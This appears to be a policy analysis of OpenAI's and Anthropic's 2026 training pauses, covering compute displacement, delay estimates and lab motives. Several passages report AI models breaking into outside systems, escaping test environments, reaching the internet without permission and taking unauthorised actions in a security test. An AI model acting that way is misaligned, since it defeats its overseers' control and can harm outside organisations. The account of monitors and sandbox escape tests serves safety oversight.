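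Anthropic has since moved closer to what Williams and Freund wanted. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If a law made all the leading American labs slow down together, they would have less need for competitor clauses, and any machines a lab freed up would be less useful to its American rivals.

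Until then, neither SB 53 nor the European code controls who can use the compute that a pause frees up. Google could halt DeepMind's research, rent the idle chips to Anthropic the next day, and still comply with both.

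## What happened when labs paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed training four times in the second half of 2026. Both mainly rent their compute, so if rivals quickly get the machines that a pause frees, these pauses should show some sign of it. The test is rough because the pauses were short and covered only part of each lab's work.

| Pause | Dates | Trigger | What stopped | What continued |
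|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks from about late July; largest run still on hold on 18 August | Models under test broke into outside systems | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and many other research jobs | Smaller training runs, evaluations |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks, announced around 1 September | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Sales of existing models, security work |
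| OpenAI, September | After 20 September, until 1 October | A model under test reached the internet without permission | Training and running its most capable models | Security testing |
| Anthropic, winter | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | No incident | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Other research, sales of existing models |

### OpenAI's summer halt

OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and suspended the riskiest uses of frontier models in its research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could restart. On 18 August, OpenAI gave details of a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which began in late July according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026).

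A second concern then prolonged the slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI still had many Astra research jobs to move to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment jobs first, so safety researchers got some of their computing back before capabilities researchers did.

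OpenAI's new safeguards also use compute. Automated monitors now check what its strongest models do during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference compute they cover. If half of its research compute is inference of this kind and it adds no chips, OpenAI could do about 9% less research computing, and by the square-root rule its research would slow by nearly 5%. Over a year it would lose more than two weeks of progress, which is longer than the halt in reinforcement learning lasted. The monitors would be using the machines, so none would become free for rivals.

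### Anthropic's summer halt

When OpenAI announced its halt, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

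Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

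If Anthropic stopped soon after the incidents, its halt overlapped with OpenAI's, and two of the world's largest renters of compute paused some of their training at the same time without any agreement. They were probably reacting to similar incidents rather than to each other, since neither had announced a training halt when OpenAI's began.

### OpenAI's September halt

On 20 September an OpenAI model under test got onto the internet despite the controls the company had announced a month earlier. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said it had again paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn quotes Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, as saying that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped". Stopping inference went further than the two-week halt in reinforcement learning because it also kept researchers from using the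 models in their work.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the halt lasted eleven days at most. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company spent the time strengthening its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. These tests needed chips, so at least some of OpenAI's research compute probably went to security. It is unclear whether the largest run, on hold since the summer, restarted at the same time.

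### Anthropic's delay until January

Anthropic announced its second pause on 30 November. It had postponed pre-training to gain time to improve its next model's alignment and to protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

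OpenAI's summer halt freed chips by interrupting work already under way, whereas Anthropic delayed a run that had not begun. The chips Anthropic had earmarked for that run could stay on their existing jobs for six more weeks or, if they were new, start on other work.

Anthropic also said it would try out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

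A waiting period doesn't free any chips, because researchers keep working with the previous model and can use the same chips to do so. A lab can therefore adopt a waiting period without any risk of displacement, whether it owns or rents its compute.

### Whether rivals got the machines

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic returned or sublet any machines because of a pause, or that a rival took over capacity they freed. Several facts suggest that the labs had other uses for that capacity.

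Anthropic's summer halt was in the third quarter, when about half of its compute bill went on expensive short-term rentals. A company with spare chips would have let some of these rentals lapse. The figure covers the whole quarter, so Anthropic may have done this for a few weeks, but it was plainly still buying a lot of compute.

OpenAI had customers waiting, since it closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers in the same month as its second halt. But it might have needed the chips back within days, which made them a poor basis for selling subscriptions that last for months. It may also have been using the chips for security tests and smaller training runs.

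The winter delay also probably isn't why Anthropic reportedly decided to give up some of SpaceX's H200 chips. The chips become available in early 2027, when Anthropic expects to start pre-training and will need more compute. Google was due to begin renting chips from SpaceX in October, but those chips did not come from a paused lab.

Rental prices cannot settle the question, because other changes in the market could easily have hidden the effect of a pause. Freed capacity should push rents down, yet B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's research compute was roughly 6% of the world's total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had given up all of it, with supply fixed and a demand elasticity of 1, the earlier formula implies that rents would have fallen by about 6%. B300 rents fell four times as much between their October peak and late November.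 A two-week halt to only part of OpenAI's research would have had a much smaller effect than giving up all of its research compute.

The lack of evidence for displacement therefore only weakly suggests that it does not happen, especially because the pauses were too short to show what happens once contracts start to expire.

### How much time the delay buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

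On that estimate, Anthropic recovers more than nine tenths of the six weeks. Lifland notes that research and development continues during the delay, with help from existing models. The run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers learn before Christmas, so it should produce a better model than a run started in November would have.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. If the next model reaches customers six weeks late, Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales even if its research has barely slowed. A delay like this can cost a company a lot of revenue while giving the world little extra time.

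Lifland estimates that the 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

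A waiting period has a larger effect than the pre-training delay because it applies to every new frontier model instead of happening once. It also slows the process that worries Lifland most, in which each model speeds up the work on its successor. Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. If researchers have to use the old model for two more weeks, they do 80% of the work they could have done with the new one, and lose 2.8 days. After five models they have lost two weeks, and after ten they have lost four. This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Lifland's model.

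Lifland's figures are projections that nobody has yet been able to compare with what happened after a pause. He describes the estimates for the longer waiting period as highly uncertain medians from wide distributions, and thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. He also assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's 14-day version covers only models that advance the frontier. If the two-week and four-week estimates use the same assumption, they are probably too high for what Anthropic has promised.

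The results also depend on how much AI contributes to research. If today's models contribute less than Lifland assumes, a two-week ban on using the newest one would matter less, and the late start of a large training run would matter more. METR calculated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which is consistent with a large contribution from AI. At that speed, a lab that really stopped for a month would forgo about as much progress as it used to make in two months.

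The AI Futures Project also has a policy position to defend. It wants labs to cap the compute they spend on capabilities research, and Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Readers may doubt the project's model and its exact figures for Anthropic's delay, but it is hard to dispute the basic reason for expecting a small effect, which is that other research continues.

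The effect could be larger because Anthropic moved staff from frontier work to alignment and other projects. If many of them would otherwise have been improving the next model, Anthropic could lose more than a few days, even though its machines are still running.

### What Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did

None of the labs that own their compute has announced a comparable pause. They had similar reasons to consider one, since Axios wrote in August that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents. Meta had found its models escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), but Meta carried on while OpenAI slowed down.

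The two labs that paused in 2026 both rent their compute, so there is no owner's pause to compare with theirs. If fear of displacement had decided which labs paused, owners should have found pausing easier, because they could have kept their machines from rivals. But the renters may have had more serious incidents or faced more pressure to respond, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of ownership.

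OpenAI and Anthropic responded to each other mostly with proposals. A few hours after Amodei announced the winter delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. In describing the essay, Lotz mentions no new halt at OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

The most concrete exchange concerned pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each lab promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring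 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned of three drawbacks to basing limits on loss.

A limit on loss would not cover gains from reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay within the limit while making the same pre-trained model much better at writing code or finding security flaws. OpenAI's summer halt stopped reinforcement learning, so it would not have shown up in the company's loss figures. Anthropic's winter delay might show up, because the next point on its loss curve should arrive at least six weeks late.

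Publishing these figures is a modest step, but labs rarely share them. Each company now knows more about how fast the other's pre-training has improved, but neither has agreed to stop if the other does.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan.

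The letter later reached 1,224 signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that it asked for ways to coordinate in future and did not call for an immediate slowdown. A signatory could therefore keep building frontier models without contradicting the letter.

Critics still found it self-serving. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists their complaints, including that the companies wanted to shape regulation in their favour, that the signatories were showing off their virtue, and that they were naive about China. Others objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

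OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of that work in the same summer because of the incidents, though some people in the industry credited the letter. OpenAI had restricted its research models as soon as it discovered the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, well before the letter made news at the end of the month. The letter may still have encouraged the companies to hold back for longer or to be more open about it.

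A pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI called the summer pauses a possible success for the letter, but wanted the next pause to happen "proactively", before anyone lost control of a model. Anthropic's winter delay is closer to what the commentator wanted, since the company says no incident caused it.

### Whether the pauses suited the labs

Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars when they announced their summer pauses. Nolan wrote that they seemed to be competing to look the most concerned about safety, without slowing so much that customers would leave for a better model. A short pause suits that aim because it attracts attention without delaying development much.

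Anthropic announced its winter delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so it was not trying to win over buyers in the share offering. It might still have wanted to please regulators. One reader of StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) was suspicious because the delay would end around when the new Congress took its seats.

Another reader asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pre-training a group of models and already planned to use its compute for the later stages of training. If so, it would have lost almost nothing by waiting until January to start the next run, and it would have used its machines as much as before.

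People who defended Anthropic in the same discussion replied that faking a pause would be foolish, because an employee would probably expose it and the company would lose much of its credibility for a gain of a few weeks. They also pointed to the researchers Anthropic had moved to safety work, which is a real sacrifice however the company uses its chips. These are good reasons to doubt outright deception, but the delay could be sincere and still fall at a convenient point in Anthropic's schedule.

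Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not, or has had little choice. OpenAI says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's halts are poor evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety. Its agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, and it later informed more than 100 organisations about such incidents. Any company in that position would have strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix its systems. The same is largely true of Anthropic's summer halt.

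The winter delay is better evidence of restraint, because Anthropic could have started the run in November and no incident forced it to wait. But if Lifland is right, the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress towards dangerous capabilities, so it does not show that the company would accept a serious setback.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses "a good first step". He told Nolan that labs need to slow down in ways that others can predict and verify, instead of deciding case by case. In Anthropic's case, the METR team already working inside the company could check what ran on the chips set aside for the delayed model. If those chips ran reinforcement learning for another frontier model during the six weeks, suspicion of the pause was largely justified.
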